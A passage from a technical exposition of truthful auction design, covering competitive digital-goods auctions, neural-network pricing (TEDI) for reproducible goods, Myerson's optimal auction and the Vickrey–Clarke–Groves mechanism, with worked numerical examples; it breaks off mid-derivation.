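An auction has a *competitive ratio* of $\beta$ if its revenue, averaged over its own coin tosses, is at least $F^{(2)}(b)/\beta$ for every list of bids $b$. A lower ratio is better. In the example with 10 and 90 bidders, $F^{(2)}$ is 100, so the deterministic rule cannot have a ratio below 10.

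A seller who could charge everyone their full value would sometimes earn much more than $F$. If 100 bidders have values of 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 1 dollar, the values add up to about 519 dollars, but no single price earns more than 100. Goldberg and colleagues justify using $F$ as the benchmark by proving that, for any list of bids, no *monotone* auction earns more than $F$ on average. An auction is monotone if, for any two bidders and any price both could afford, the higher bidder is at least as likely as the lower one to win at that price or less. The random-sampling auction is monotone.

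Economists more often judge a mechanism by its lowest revenue in dollars or by its largest shortfall from the optimum. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares these criteria with the worst ratio of revenue to the optimum, for a seller who knows only that one buyer's value is between 1 dollar and some maximum, such as 100 dollars. The seller maximises the lowest revenue by always charging 1 dollar. Drawing a random price between about 37 and 100 dollars minimises the largest shortfall, but earns nothing from a buyer with a value of 30 dollars. Spreading the random price over the whole range maximises the worst ratio, and earns on average about 18 per cent of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Only the ratio remains informative when values can be arbitrarily small or large.

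### How good random sampling is

The random-sampling auction cannot have a ratio below 4, as an example with two bidders shows. If their values differ slightly but are both close to $v$, the benchmark is about $2v$. Half the time, the coin flips put both bidders in the same group, which leaves no bids in the other group to set their price, and the seller earns nothing. Otherwise, each bidder faces the other's bid as a price, and only the higher bidder buys. The average revenue is therefore about $v/2$, a quarter of the benchmark.

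Proving that the auction never does much worse took longer. *Competitive Auctions* guarantees only $1/7600$ of the benchmark, and Feige and colleagues improved this to $1/15$ in 2005. The best proven guarantee is $1/4.68$, from *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* by Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), who also prove $1/4$ whenever at least six bids reach the benchmark's price. *Auctions with Price Predictions* by Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026) still cites $1/4.68$ as the best bound and describes $1/4$ as a widely held conjecture.

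Alaei and colleagues analyse the coin tosses separately from the bids. Let $A$ be the group without the highest bidder and $B$ the other group. The proof counts only the revenue from $B$. The price computed from $A$ would earn at least as much in $A$ as the benchmark's price would, so if $A$ contains 40 per cent of the benchmark's buyers, it would earn at least 40 per cent of the benchmark. The same price can earn less in $B$ than in $A$ only if $B$ contains fewer of the top bidders. The proof bounds this loss by the worst imbalance between the groups among the top $j$ bidders, over all $j$. This imbalance and $A$'s share of the benchmark's buyers depend only on how the coins landed, so a computer can bound their average product without knowing the bids.

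More bidders help, but they do not always bring the auction's revenue close to the benchmark. Goldberg and colleagues show that if all values lie between 1 and a fixed maximum, the auction's revenue approaches that of the best single price as the number of bidders grows. Alaei and colleagues show that if values have no maximum, there are bids for which the auction earns less than $1/2.65$ of the benchmark, however many buyers the best price attracts.

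Using the two groups differently gives a ratio of 4 with a much shorter proof. The seller computes the best single-price revenue from each group and tries to collect that amount, $R$, from the other group. The seller finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ highest bids in that other group are all at least $R/k$, and charges those bidders $R/k$ each. If no such $k$ exists, nobody in that group buys.

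By the theorem, this rule must be equivalent to offering each bidder a price that doesn't depend on her own bid, even though it seems to use that bid. Ann's price is $R/k$ for the largest $k$ such that at least $k-1$ *other* bidders in her group bid $R/k$ or more.

The seller always collects at least the smaller of the two targets. If the benchmark sells to $k$ bidders and the coin flips put $k'$ of them in one group and $k''$ in the other, the smaller target is at least $\min(k', k'')/k$ of the benchmark. This fraction averages one quarter for $k = 2$ or $3$ and more for every larger $k$. An auction with a better worst-case guarantee can still collect less on particular bids. With the split of 6 and 44 against 4 and 46, this auction collects 50 dollars and the random-sampling auction collects 90.

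### The best possible ratio

No truthful auction, even a randomized one, can have a ratio below about 2.42 for all numbers of bidders. To prove this, Goldberg and colleagues draw each bidder's value independently from a distribution in which it exceeds $y$ with probability $1/y$, for every $y \ge 1$. Offering a bidder any price $p \ge 1$ then earns 1 dollar on average, because the bidder buys with probability $1/p$. Since a bidder's price cannot depend on their own value, no truthful auction with $n$ bidders earns more than $n$ dollars on average.

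The benchmark benefits from hindsight. With two bidders, it is twice the lower value. The lower value exceeds $y$ with probability $1/y^2$, so it averages

$$1 + \int_1^\infty \frac{dy}{y^2} = 2,$$

and the benchmark averages 4 dollars. The auction earns at most 2, so for some bids it must earn no more than half the benchmark. For $n$ bidders, the same comparison gives a lower bound of

$$\lambda_n = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{(-1)^{j+1}}{n^j} \left(1 + \frac{1}{j}\right) \binom{n-1}{j} .$$

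This is 2 for two bidders and $13/6$ for three, and it rises towards about 2.42.

The second-price auction achieves the bound $\lambda_n$ for two bidders, because it earns the lower value. Hartline and McGrew found an auction that achieves it for three. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014) proved in *Optimal Competitive Auctions* that some truthful auction achieves it for every $n$.

Their proof gives an exact test for any benchmark $f$ that never falls when a bid rises. Let $S$ be a set of bid lists that remains closed under raising bids, and let $S_i$ contain the lists of other bids that some bid by player $i$ would complete to a list in $S$. A truthful auction with ratio $\lambda$ exists if and only if, for every such $S$,

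$$\int_S f(b)\, w(b)\, db \;\le\; \lambda \sum_i \int_{S_i} w(b_{-i})\, db_{-i},$$

where $w$ multiplies together a factor of $1/b_j^2$ for each bid. These factors are the densities of the distribution in the lower-bound proof. The left side is therefore the benchmark's average revenue from $S$, and the sum on the right is an upper limit on what a truthful auction can collect there.

If the test fails for some $S$, the auction cannot earn enough on all of its bid lists. If it holds for every $S$, Chen and colleagues construct an auction. They start with zero revenue everywhere and raise it in steps chosen so that the test still holds for the revenue yet to be covered. They then show by induction on the number of bidders that $F^{(2)}$ passes the test with $\lambda = \lambda_n$.

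In a small example from the paper, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, and the seller wants to earn an average of 3.50 when both values are 2 and 1.50 otherwise. Under the construction, the seller offers the first bidder a price of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and offers the second a price equal to the first one's bid. This meets both targets, but it treats the two bidders differently even though the targets are symmetric between them.

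Chen and colleagues say that the construction may take exponentially many steps for some benchmarks, so it is not an efficient algorithm. It must choose price probabilities that satisfy a revenue condition for every possible list of bids. With 100 bidders and ten possible values, there are $10^{100}$ lists, or about four trillion if the auction ignores the order of the bidders. In 2014, the best ratio Chen and colleagues could cite for an earlier auction that works with any number of bidders was 3.12.

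### Buyers who arrive in sequence, and predicted prices

*Competitive analysis via benchmark decomposition* (2014) describes a general method for adapting a digital-goods auction to buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. The method at most doubles the ratio, so the optimal auction would have a ratio of at most about 4.84 in this setting.

Prasad and colleagues study a seller who has a prediction of the best single price, for example from past sales. The prediction must not depend on the current bids, or a bidder could influence their own menu. The seller posts the predicted price to everyone with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise runs an optimal auction that does not use the prediction. If the prediction is correct, the seller earns at least a share $c = \alpha$ of $F$. If it is wrong, the seller earns at least a share $r = (1-\alpha)/\lambda_n$ of $F^{(2)}$. With many bidders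 and $\alpha = 1/2$, the two shares are 50 per cent and about 21 per cent.

Prasad and colleagues prove that no universally truthful auction can improve one guarantee without weakening the other, because every such auction satisfies

$$c + \lambda_n r \le 1 .$$

A seller who wants the full revenue from a correct prediction must therefore give up all protection against a wrong one. But according to Prasad and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed an auction that uses predictions of every bidder's value. It earns the sum of all the values when the predictions are correct, and still has a ratio of $\lambda_n + 2$ when they are wrong.

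## Learned price functions for goods that can be reproduced

In the digital-goods auctions above, each bidder wants one copy of the same good, so the seller needs one price per bidder. A seller with many different downloads has to price every bundle and every lottery, for each bidder and for each combination of the other bids. The product theorem still guarantees that the players' choices form a feasible outcome, so the remaining problem is to find good prices.

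Ma and colleagues built TEDI (for "truthful, expressive and dimension-insensitive") to do this with a neural network. Their seller has many examples of players' types, drawn from the distribution the seller expects to face. The preprint dates from June 2025. The version they presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, adds tests with up to ten players.

### Why lists become too long

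Suppose a single buyer values each of $m$ goods at either 0 or 1 dollar, independently and with equal probability. Pricing each good at 1 dollar earns $m/2$ dollars on average. This equals the buyer's expected total value for the goods, so no individually rational mechanism can earn more.

Written as a list, this menu has $2^m$ entries, one for every bundle, and the seller needs them all. To collect the full value from every type, the seller must sell each type exactly the goods it wants. If a bundle contained an extra good at no extra charge, a buyer who also wanted that good could take the bundle and keep some of its value. With ten goods there are 1,024 entries, each with ten probabilities and a price, or 11,264 numbers in all. The price function

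$$\pi(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_m$$

describes the same menu with one number per good. Ma and colleagues show that their network can represent it with $m+1$ parameters, one of which cancels out.

The main single-buyer comparison for TEDI is MenuNet, from *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks* (2018). MenuNet's network always receives the same input, the number 1, and outputs a complete list of entries and prices. A second network simulates the buyer and picks an entry. In the test with ten 0-or-1 goods, MenuNet's list had 832 entries and earned 4.06 dollars, while TEDI earned 4.91 and the optimum was 5.

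The length of the list explains only a small part of MenuNet's loss. The larger problem is that training didn't find a good list. A seller could delete 192 of the 252 five-good bundles from the full list, leaving 832 entries. If ties go to the seller, buyers who wanted a deleted bundle would buy four of its goods instead and pay a dollar less. The seller would lose 19 cents on average and still earn 4.81 dollars.

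The tests with more goods support the same conclusion. MenuNet earned 6.57 dollars from 20 goods and 13.70 from 40. Its training missed a better menu with only one entry, a single price for all the goods together, which earned 6.94 and 14.76 dollars.

### A network that computes prices

TEDI sets player $i$'s prices with the formula

$$\pi_i(x_i;\, t'_{-i}) = f(x_i, t'_{-i}) - f(0, t'_{-i}),$$

where $f$ is the output of the neural network. The network receives the outcome it has to price and the other players' reports, but never player $i$'s own report, so the menu cannot depend on it. Subtracting $f(0, t'_{-i})$ makes the price of nothing exactly zero, which secures individual rationality. It costs a revenue-seeking seller nothing, because a menu that paid players for taking nothing could raise all its prices by that amount without changing anyone's choice.

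By Theorem 2.9, the seller can restrict the search to prices that are convex in the player's own outcome. TEDI builds convexity into the network. The download menu from earlier, with a half chance for 4 dollars and the program for 10, shows the principle. Its price function is

$$\pi(x) = \max(8x,\; 12x - 2),$$

the larger of two straight lines. TEDI's network computes many such linear functions of $x_i$, divides them into groups and keeps the largest value in each group. Further layers add up these values with positive weights and take maxima again. A maximum of convex functions is convex, and so is a sum with positive weights, so the final price is convex whatever numbers the training produces.

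Ordinary neural networks compute the slopes and constants, such as the 8, 12 and −2 in the example, from the other players' reports. Ann's prices can therefore depend on Ben's report in complicated ways, as long as they change continuously with it.

Using several groups keeps the network small. Suppose each of $m$ goods has its own price function made of two straight lines, like the one for the download. The sum of these functions needs $2^m$ linear functions if it is written as a single maximum, one for each combination of lines, but only $2m$ if each good has its own group. When Ma and colleagues replaced their network with one that takes a single maximum, the result in a test with three players and ten goods fell from 1.73 to 0.90.

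Ma and colleagues prove that the network can approximate every continuous price function that is convex in the player's own outcome, and that some setting of its parameters comes as close as desired to the best truthful mechanism. Training may not find that setting. They assume that no single type has positive probability, so their proof does not cover the 0-or-1 example. The conclusion still holds there because a price of 99 cents per good avoids ties and earns 99 per cent of the optimum.

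### Finding a player's best choice

Once the prices are fixed, the mechanism has to solve

$$\max_{x_i \in [0,1]^m} \; t'_i \cdot x_i - \pi_i(x_i;\, t'_{-i})$$

for each player. The first term is linear and the price is convex, so the difference is concave. Its graph has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and a computer can find the top by repeatedly stepping uphill.

With the earlier price function $\pi(x) = x^2/2$, the utility of a player of type 0.6 has slope $0.6 - x$ at a chance of $x$. A search that starts at zero and moves by half the slope at each step goes to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching the best choice of 0.6. Ma and colleagues use 5,000 steps for each combination of reports in their tests.

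### Training on softened choices

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to raise the seller's average result over 65,536 sampled combinations of types. Methods that learn lists spread each choice smoothly over the entries during training. TEDI has no entries, so it spreads the choice over all possible outcomes, with probability density

$$q_i(x_i) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i(x_i)}}{Z_i}.$$

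Here $u_i(x_i)$ is the player's utility from $x_i$ at the current prices, and $Z_i$ makes the total probability equal to 1. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the density more tightly around the best choice. If a good costs 10 cents less than it is worth to a buyer, the softened buyer chooses, on average, a 63 per cent chance of getting the good when $\beta = 16$ and a 98 per cent chance when $\beta = 512$. TEDI raises $\beta$ during training, usually to 512.

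The seller's average result now changes smoothly with the prices, and Ma and colleagues derive a formula for its gradient. If $u_0$ is the seller's result, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[u_0] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta u_0] \;+\; \operatorname{Cov}\Big(u_0,\; \nabla_\theta \sum_i \beta\, u_i\Big).$$

The average on the right gives the effect of new prices on players who keep choosing the same outcomes, and the covariance gives the effect of players changing their choices. The covariance arises because the logarithm of $q_i$ is $\beta u_i - \log Z_i$, whose derivative is $\beta \nabla_\theta u_i$ minus the average of $\beta \nabla_\theta u_i$. Multiplying this difference by $u_0$ and averaging gives a covariance.

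With one good at a price of $\theta$ per unit of probability, the buyer's utility is $(t - \theta)x$ and the seller receives $\theta x$. The formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[x] - \beta\theta \operatorname{Var}(x).$$

Suppose the price and the buyer's value are both 50 cents and $\beta = 16$. The buyer is indifferent, so the softened choice is uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of $1/2$ and a variance of $1/12$. The gradient is $0.5 - 0.67 = -0.17$, so the seller should cut the price for this buyer.

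To estimate the covariance, TEDI draws two independent choices, $y$ and $z$, for each player in each sample. It multiplies the difference in the seller's result between $y$ and $z$ by the difference in the players' utility gradients, then halves the product. On average, the halved product equals the covariance. This method avoids calculating $Z_i$, which would be a ten-dimensional integral for ten goods.

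The draws come from *Langevin dynamics*, a random walk that tends uphill. Each step moves a draw $y$ to

$$y + \eta\, \nabla u_i(y) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard normal distribution. After enough small steps, the draws approximately follow $q_i$. Since one update of the network changes the prices only slightly, TEDI doesn't start the walk again each time. It continues from the previous draws, with 2 steps per update for one buyer and 16 for three. The draws lag a little behind the prices, so the gradient estimates are not exact.

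Convexity matters a great deal for this procedure, though it has no bearing on truthfulness. If utility had several separate peaks, the walk could take very long to move between them. When Ma and colleagues replaced their network with an ordinary one that does not guarantee convex prices, it earned nothing in all but one test. They suspect that the sampling broke down.

TEDI softens choices only during training.

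### Production and copying costs

In most of the tests with several players, the seller pays a one-time cost $c_p$ to produce a good, a cost $c_d$ for each copy, or both. The total cost is

$$\sum_j \Big( c_p \max_i x_{ij} + c_d \sum_i x_{ij} \Big),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is player $i$'s chance of receiving good $j$. The maximum assumes that the seller draws the lots jointly. If Ann has a half chance of a program and Ben a 30 per cent chance, the seller can draw one random number between 0 and 1, serve Ann if it is below 0.5 and also serve Ben if it is below 0.3. The seller then has to write the program half the time, whereas separate draws would require it 65 per cent of the time.

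Like the shared network link in the video-stream example, a production cost connects the players' prices. Copying costs create no such connection.

The following table shows the seller's average profit in ten of the tests. Buyers' values are between 0 and 1 dollar and are either uniformly distributed or "0-or-1". In the tests with three or ten buyers, the learned lists come from a version of GemNet that Ma and colleagues adapted to reproducible goods.

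| Buyers, goods and costs | TEDI | Learned lists | Goods sold separately | One bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer, 10 uniform goods | 3.462 | 3.447 | 2.500 | 3.448 |
| 1 buyer, 20 uniform goods | 7.524 | 7.526 | 5.000 | 7.525 |
| 1 buyer, 10 0-or-1 goods | 4.913 | 4.057 | 5.000 | 3.306 |
| 1 buyer, 40 0-or-1 goods | 19.643 | 13.703 | 20.000 | 14.762 |
| 3 buyers, 2 uniform goods, production 1 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.260 | 0 |
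| 3 buyers, 10 uniform goods, production 1 | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.302 | 0.362 |
| 3 buyers, 30 uniform goods, production 1 | 5.877 | 5.202 | 3.906 | 5.331 |
| 3 buyers, 10 0-or-1 goods, production 1 | 5.809 | 1.331 | 6.251 | 0 |
| 3 buyers, 10 uniform goods, copying 0.5 | 2.199 | 1.285 | 1.875 | 0.471 |
| 10 buyers, 10 uniform goods, copying 0.5 | 7.314 | 4.683 | 6.254 | 1.575 |

In 10 of the 13 settings in the conference version, TEDI earned more than every other truthful method listed, although the count given in the text is 9 of 12. Its lead over learned lists is largest for 0-or-1 goods and for settings with copying costs, where a single bundle price does badly.

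The rows with copying costs allow a check on the training. If values are independent and copying is the only cost, the seller learns nothing useful about a buyer from the other bids. Every buyer should then get the same menu, and the result per buyer should not depend on the number of buyers. TEDI earned 0.733 per buyer with three buyers and 0.731 with ten. The learned lists earned 0.428 and 0.468, less than they could have, even though the problem amounts to serving one buyer several times.

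With costs, the learned lists used as baselines sometimes got stuck on selling nothing, so Ma and colleagues retrained them from new random starting points until they earned something. They also gave the different methods roughly comparable amounts of computation. For three buyers and ten goods, TEDI trained in 29 minutes and the learned lists in 17, but for thirty goods TEDI took 49 minutes and the lists 108.

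TEDI also works when the organiser is buying. In the preprint, a buyer wants one unit of each of ten goods, each worth 1 dollar, and three sellers have costs between 0 and 1 dollar for each good. Each seller chooses from a menu what to supply and for what payment. The product condition holds because the buyer agrees to accept and pay for duplicates, even though they are worthless. TEDI's result was 5.51, compared with 5.31 for buying each good separately and 5.13 for learned lists. With twenty goods, the figures were 11.15, 10.63 and 8.81.

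### Where other methods earn more

For 20 uniform goods and one buyer, the revenues from TEDI, the learned list and the single bundle price are within two tenths of a cent of each other, about the size of the test's sampling error. The straight-jacket auction of Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias earned more, 7.563, with bundle prices calculated from 33 million samples. Its formula for those prices is optimal for up to six uniform goods and may be optimal for more. Ma and colleagues attribute TEDI's weak result to the limit on $\beta$ and to the strength of the bundle price, which leaves little to gain.

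The same formula narrowly beat TEDI with ten uniform goods, by 3.475 to 3.462, but the conference version leaves it out of the comparison. TEDI charges 3.94 for all ten goods, close to the formula's 3.99. But it charges 1.22 for the first good alone and 1.17 for the last, while the formula charges 0.91 for any single good. No good is worth more than 1 dollar, so nobody would buy either one alone at TEDI's prices. Buyers who want only one good out of ten are so rare that they barely affect training, and the network isn't constrained to price identical goods alike. Ma and colleagues suggest building in that symmetry.

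With three buyers and two goods, learned lists earned 0.275 and TEDI earned 0.268. A list of 320 entries can cover the possible pairs of probabilities quite finely, so a price function has little advantage.

For 0-or-1 goods, selling separately is optimal, and a short calculation accounts for nearly all of TEDI's shortfall. Suppose TEDI learns to charge $1-\delta$ for each good. A buyer who wants the good gains only $\delta$ from it, so in training the softened buyer takes an average chance of about $1 - 1/(\beta\delta)$. A small discount therefore loses sales in training, while a large one gives away revenue. The two losses together are smallest at

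$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta}}.$$

For one buyer with 0-or-1 goods, Ma and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 4,096, which makes $\delta$ equal to $1/64$ and the price about 98.4 cents. Real buyers who want a good then buy it for certain. Ten goods earn $5 \times 0.984 = 4.92$ dollars, compared with the 4.91 dollars that TEDI earned.

With three buyers and a production cost of 1 dollar, the seller can charge each buyer 1 dollar for a good that at least one other buyer wants, and refuse to sell it otherwise. Exactly two buyers want a given good with probability $3/8$, and the profit is then 1 dollar. All three want it with probability $1/8$, and the profit is then 2 dollars. The expected profit is $5/8$ of a dollar per good, or 6.25 dollars for ten goods. Since this is the entire expected surplus, no individually rational mechanism can earn more.

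TEDI's network can represent these prices too. But $\beta$ stopped at 512 here, and the best discount for softened buyers is about 3.9 cents after allowing for the production cost. The seller makes $9/8$ sales per good on average, so the discount costs 44 cents over ten goods and leaves 5.81, which is what TEDI earned. By the same reasoning, TEDI would earn about 6.09 if $\beta$ were raised to 4,096, as long as the sampling still worked.

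Another method, RegretNet, often has higher reported revenue than TEDI, but it is not truthful. It learns allocations and payments directly, and penalises players' possible gains from lying without ruling them out. For two uniform goods it earned 0.553, more than the 0.549 that the best truthful menu earns, although Ma and colleagues measured an average gain from lying of only 0.0003.

### Exact guarantees and approximate ones

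As with learned lists, poor training lowers TEDI's revenue without making it less truthful. But TEDI is exactly truthful only if it finds the player's exact best choice, and a numerical search finds it only approximately. A learned list avoids this problem because a computer can compare all its entries.

The search error limits how much a player can gain by lying. Suppose the search gives an honest player an entry whose utility is at most $\epsilon$ below the best. A lie can only lead to another entry on the same menu, so it gains the player at most $\epsilon$. Ma and colleagues measured errors below one millionth of a dollar on their test samples, but this does not bound the error for every report.

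Concavity offers a way to check each result. A concave function lies below its tangents, so if $g_j$ is the slope of the player's utility in the chance of good $j$ at the point where the search stopped, then

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \sum_j \max\big\{\, g_j(1 - x_j),\; -g_j x_j \,\big\}.$$

The seller can calculate the right-hand side and continue the search if that value is too large. If the search stopped at an entry worse for the player than nothing, the mechanism could give the player nothing and charge 0 dollars, which would preserve individual rationality.

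The seller's revenue is more sensitive to search errors than the players' utility, because utility is nearly flat around its peak. With the price function $x^2/2$, a player of type 0.6 who gets a chance of 0.599 instead of 0.6 loses half a millionth of a dollar in utility but pays the seller about six ten-thousandths of a dollar less. Ma and colleagues accordingly report errors of up to a thousandth in the seller's result.

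TEDI's compact prices also require that the goods' values add up. For goods like the pair of shoes, the outcome would need a probability for every bundle, which means $2^m$ coordinates, and TEDI would lose its advantage over a list. BundleFlow, by Wang and colleagues, handles such goods, but only for a single buyer.

The players' separate choices are feasible together only because the seller commits to producing what they choose, even at a loss. Ma and colleagues accept such losses, which already lower the average that training maximises. They say, however, that TEDI cannot be applied directly to goods that exist in only one copy.

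Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* applies a similar technique to *affine maximiser auctions* for those goods. These auctions choose a single outcome for all players, picking the one with the highest weighted sum of reported values plus a bonus that the designer attaches to that outcome. Earlier methods learned a bonus for each outcome on a finite list, whereas Ma's neural network computes one for any outcome. Because the auction considers only feasible outcomes, the players' shares always fit together. The drawback is that not all truthful mechanisms are affine maximisers. In the TEDI tests with three buyers and two goods, an affine maximiser with a finite list earned 0.221, less than the 0.260 from selling the goods separately.

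## One item, several bidders: prices that coordinate the choices

A seller with a single disc needs menus that stop two bidders from choosing it. Suppose Ann values the disc at 10 dollars, Ben at 7 and Carla at 4. If the seller posts a price of 5 for everyone, both Ann and Ben accept. A price of 8 would work for these three values, but Ann and Ben would both accept it if Ben's value rose to 9, and nobody would accept it if Ann's fell to 7.

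### The second-price auction as a set of menus

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In menu form, every bidder can have the disc for the highest of the *other* bids:

| Bidder | Value | Price | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 7 | buy, for a utility of 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 10 | decline |
| Carla | 4 | 10 | decline |

Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain why honest bidding is best by listing the cases in which a false bid changes the result. A bidder who bids too low may lose a disc they would have bought at a profit, and one who bids too high may win it and pay more than it is worth to them.

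The prices keep the choices feasible. Write $b_i$ for bidder $i$'s bid and $p_i$ for the highest bid among the others. If Ann and Ben both strictly wanted the disc at their prices, then

$$b_A > p_A \ge b_B \quad \text{and} \quad b_B > p_B \ge b_A ,$$

which is impossible. The argument holds for any bids and any number of bidders. If one bid is higher than all the others, exactly one bidder buys.

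As with digital goods, every deterministic, truthful and individually rational auction of one item amounts to a set of take-it-or-leave-it offers. Guo, Liu and Conitzer explain in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) that the prices must also be set so that at most one bidder wants to accept. The seller therefore never has to ration the item, and Yokoo introduced the name "price-oriented, rationing-free" for such rules in *Characterization of Strategy/False-Name Proof Combinatorial Auction Protocols*.

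### Breaking ties jointly

If Ann and Ben both bid 10, each faces a price of 10 and is indifferent between buying and declining, so the menus alone do not settle the outcome. If indifferent bidders always buy, there are two winners. If they always decline, the disc goes unsold, although either would have paid 10 dollars. If each tosses their own coin, each failure happens a quarter of the time.

When two bidders tie for the highest bid, exactly one of them must buy. With three or more bidders, giving each a fixed rule for ties can't guarantee this. Each rule is either to buy or to decline, so at least two bidders have the same rule. If those two tie for the highest bid, either both buy or neither does.

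The decision must therefore depend on who has tied. The seller can toss one coin for both bidders, or use a priority list on which an indifferent bidder buys unless someone higher on the list has made the same bid. Honesty remains optimal however ties are broken. Guo and colleagues set ties aside because they have probability zero when bids are continuously distributed. That is enough for calculating average revenue, but people bid in whole cents, so ties can occur and a real auction needs a rule for breaking them.

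### Prices that maximise revenue

The second-price auction gives the disc to the bidder who values it most, which may not earn the seller the most money. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the auction with the highest average revenue for a seller who knows the distribution of each bidder's value. Assume that the values are independent, and let $F$ be the probability that a bidder's value is below a given number and $f$ the density. An offer at price $p$ earns $p(1 - F(p))$ on average, and

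$$p\,(1 - F(p)) = \int_p^\infty \varphi(v)\, f(v)\, dv, \qquad \varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)} .$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $p$ verifies this. The seller's average revenue is therefore the same as if a winner with value $v$ paid $\varphi(v)$, called the *virtual value*. Since the equation holds whatever the others bid, the seller does best to give the disc to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and to keep it if all virtual values are negative.

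For regular distributions, the virtual value never falls as the value rises, so this rule also has a menu form. Bidder $i$'s price is the lowest value at which they would win:

$$p_i = \min\big\{\, v : \varphi_i(v) \ge \max\big(0,\ \max_{j \ne i} \varphi_j(b_j)\big) \,\big\} .$$

The choices fit together for the same reason as before, with virtual values in place of bids.

If values are uniform between 0 and 12 dollars, the virtual value is $2v - 12$, which is negative below 6. Each bidder's price is then 6 dollars or the highest other bid, whichever is larger. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, work through such a minimum price, or *reserve*, case by case for two bidders. With two bidders and these values, both bids are below 6 a quarter of the time and nothing sells. Half the time only one bid is above 6, and that bidder pays 6. In the remaining quarter, both bids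 are above 6 and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 8. The seller earns $\frac12 \times 6 + \frac14 \times 8 = 5$ dollars on average, compared with 4 without a reserve.

When bidders differ, the best auction may not sell to the one with the higher value. Suppose Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 12 and Ben's between 0 and 20, so his virtual value is $2v - 20$. Ann's price is then the larger of 6 and $b_B - 4$, while Ben's is the larger of 10 and $b_A + 4$. If Ann bids 10 and Ben bids 12, her price is 8 and his is 14, so she gets the disc. Ben has to outbid Ann by at least 4 dollars, which makes him pay more when he wins.

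The problem is harder when values are correlated, because Ann's bid is then evidence about Ben's value, and raising it can change his virtual value as well as hers. She might win with a bid of 8 and lose with a bid of 9, which no take-it-or-leave-it price can produce. Guo and colleagues train a small neural network to imitate the rule, check it for such reversals, and raise the winner's price where needed to remove them. Raising a price cannot cause the item to be sold twice, because it can only turn buyers away. In one set of tests, their auctions earned on average 0.26 per cent less than an upper bound that truthful auctions generally cannot reach, while the best competing method fell short by 2.7 per cent.

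### Several items: the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

With several different items, a bidder's menu needs a price for every bundle. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, sets each price equal to the loss that the sale would cause to the other bidders. Let $M$ be the set of all items and $W_{-i}(T)$ the highest total value that the bidders other than $i$ could get from the items in $T$. The price of a bundle $S$ for bidder $i$ is

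$$\pi_i(S) = W_{-i}(M) - W_{-i}(M \setminus S) .$$

With one item, this is the highest of the other bids.

The mechanism carries out an allocation $(S_1, \dots, S_n)$ with the highest total value, which we can call $W$. To see that this gives everyone a best entry of their menu, take any bundle $T$ that bidder $i$ might choose. Their utility from it is

$$v_i(T) - \pi_i(T) = \big[\, v_i(T) + W_{-i}(M \setminus T) \,\big] - W_{-i}(M) .$$

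The expression in square brackets is the highest total value that any allocation can reach if bidder $i$ gets $T$. It is never more than $W$, and equals $W$ when $T = S_i$. The last term doesn't depend on $T$, so no bundle is better for bidder $i$ than $S_i$. The same argument applies to every bidder, so this allocation gives each of them a best bundle. It is feasible because the seller chose it from the feasible allocations.

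For an example, suppose the seller has a disc and a printed manual, with these values in dollars:

| Bidder | Disc | Manual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Carla | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The best allocation gives Ben the disc and Carla the manual, for a total of 13. To find Ben's price for the disc, note that Ann and Carla could get 12 from both items but only 6 from the manual alone, so he pays 6. The full menus are:

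| Bidder | Price of disc | Price of manual | Price of both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 13 | nothing |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 12 | disc, for a utility of 1 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 12 | manual, for a utility of 1 |

If Ann's value for both items rises from 12 to 14, her own prices stay the same, and she buys both for 13. Ben's price for the disc rises to 8 and Carla's price for the manual rises to 7, so both decline. Ann's report has changed everyone's menu except her own, and the choices are again feasible because no item is sold twice.

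If two allocations tie for the highest total, the seller has to pick one of them for all the bidders. Each bidder's part of either allocation is a best entry on their menu, so if they chose separately, Ben might choose his part of one and Carla her part of the other, and those parts may overlap.

VCG can earn surprisingly little. In the first version of the example, the seller collects 11 dollars, although Ann would have paid up to 12 for both items. A bidder with two accounts can reduce revenue further. Suppose Ann wants only the pair, for 8 dollars, while Ben values each item at 5. Under his own name, Ben buys both for 8. If he instead bids 8 for the disc from one account and 8 for the manual from another, each account wins its item for nothing, because the other account's bid already matches Ann's. The proof of truthfulness assumes that bidders cannot influence their own menus, but here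 each of Ben's accounts sets the other's prices. Yokoo's paper characterises the mechanisms that remain safe against such false names.

### Affine maximisers

The affine maximisers mentioned earlier generalise VCG. They select the feasible outcome $x$ with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta(x) + \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_i),$$

with positive weights $w_i$ and bonuses $\beta(x)$, possibly negative, that the designer fixes before seeing any bids. VCG has weights of 1 and no bonuses.

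Su, Si and Wang (2026), in *DiffAuction*, give a short proof that such a choice suits everyone. In their auction, advertisers compete for prominence in a single computer-generated image, so all of them have to accept the same image layout. Let $C_i(x)$ be the score without bidder $i$'s own contribution. The price of outcome $x$ for bidder $i$ is

$$\frac{\max_y C_i(y) - C_i(x)}{w_i},$$

so their utility from $x$ is

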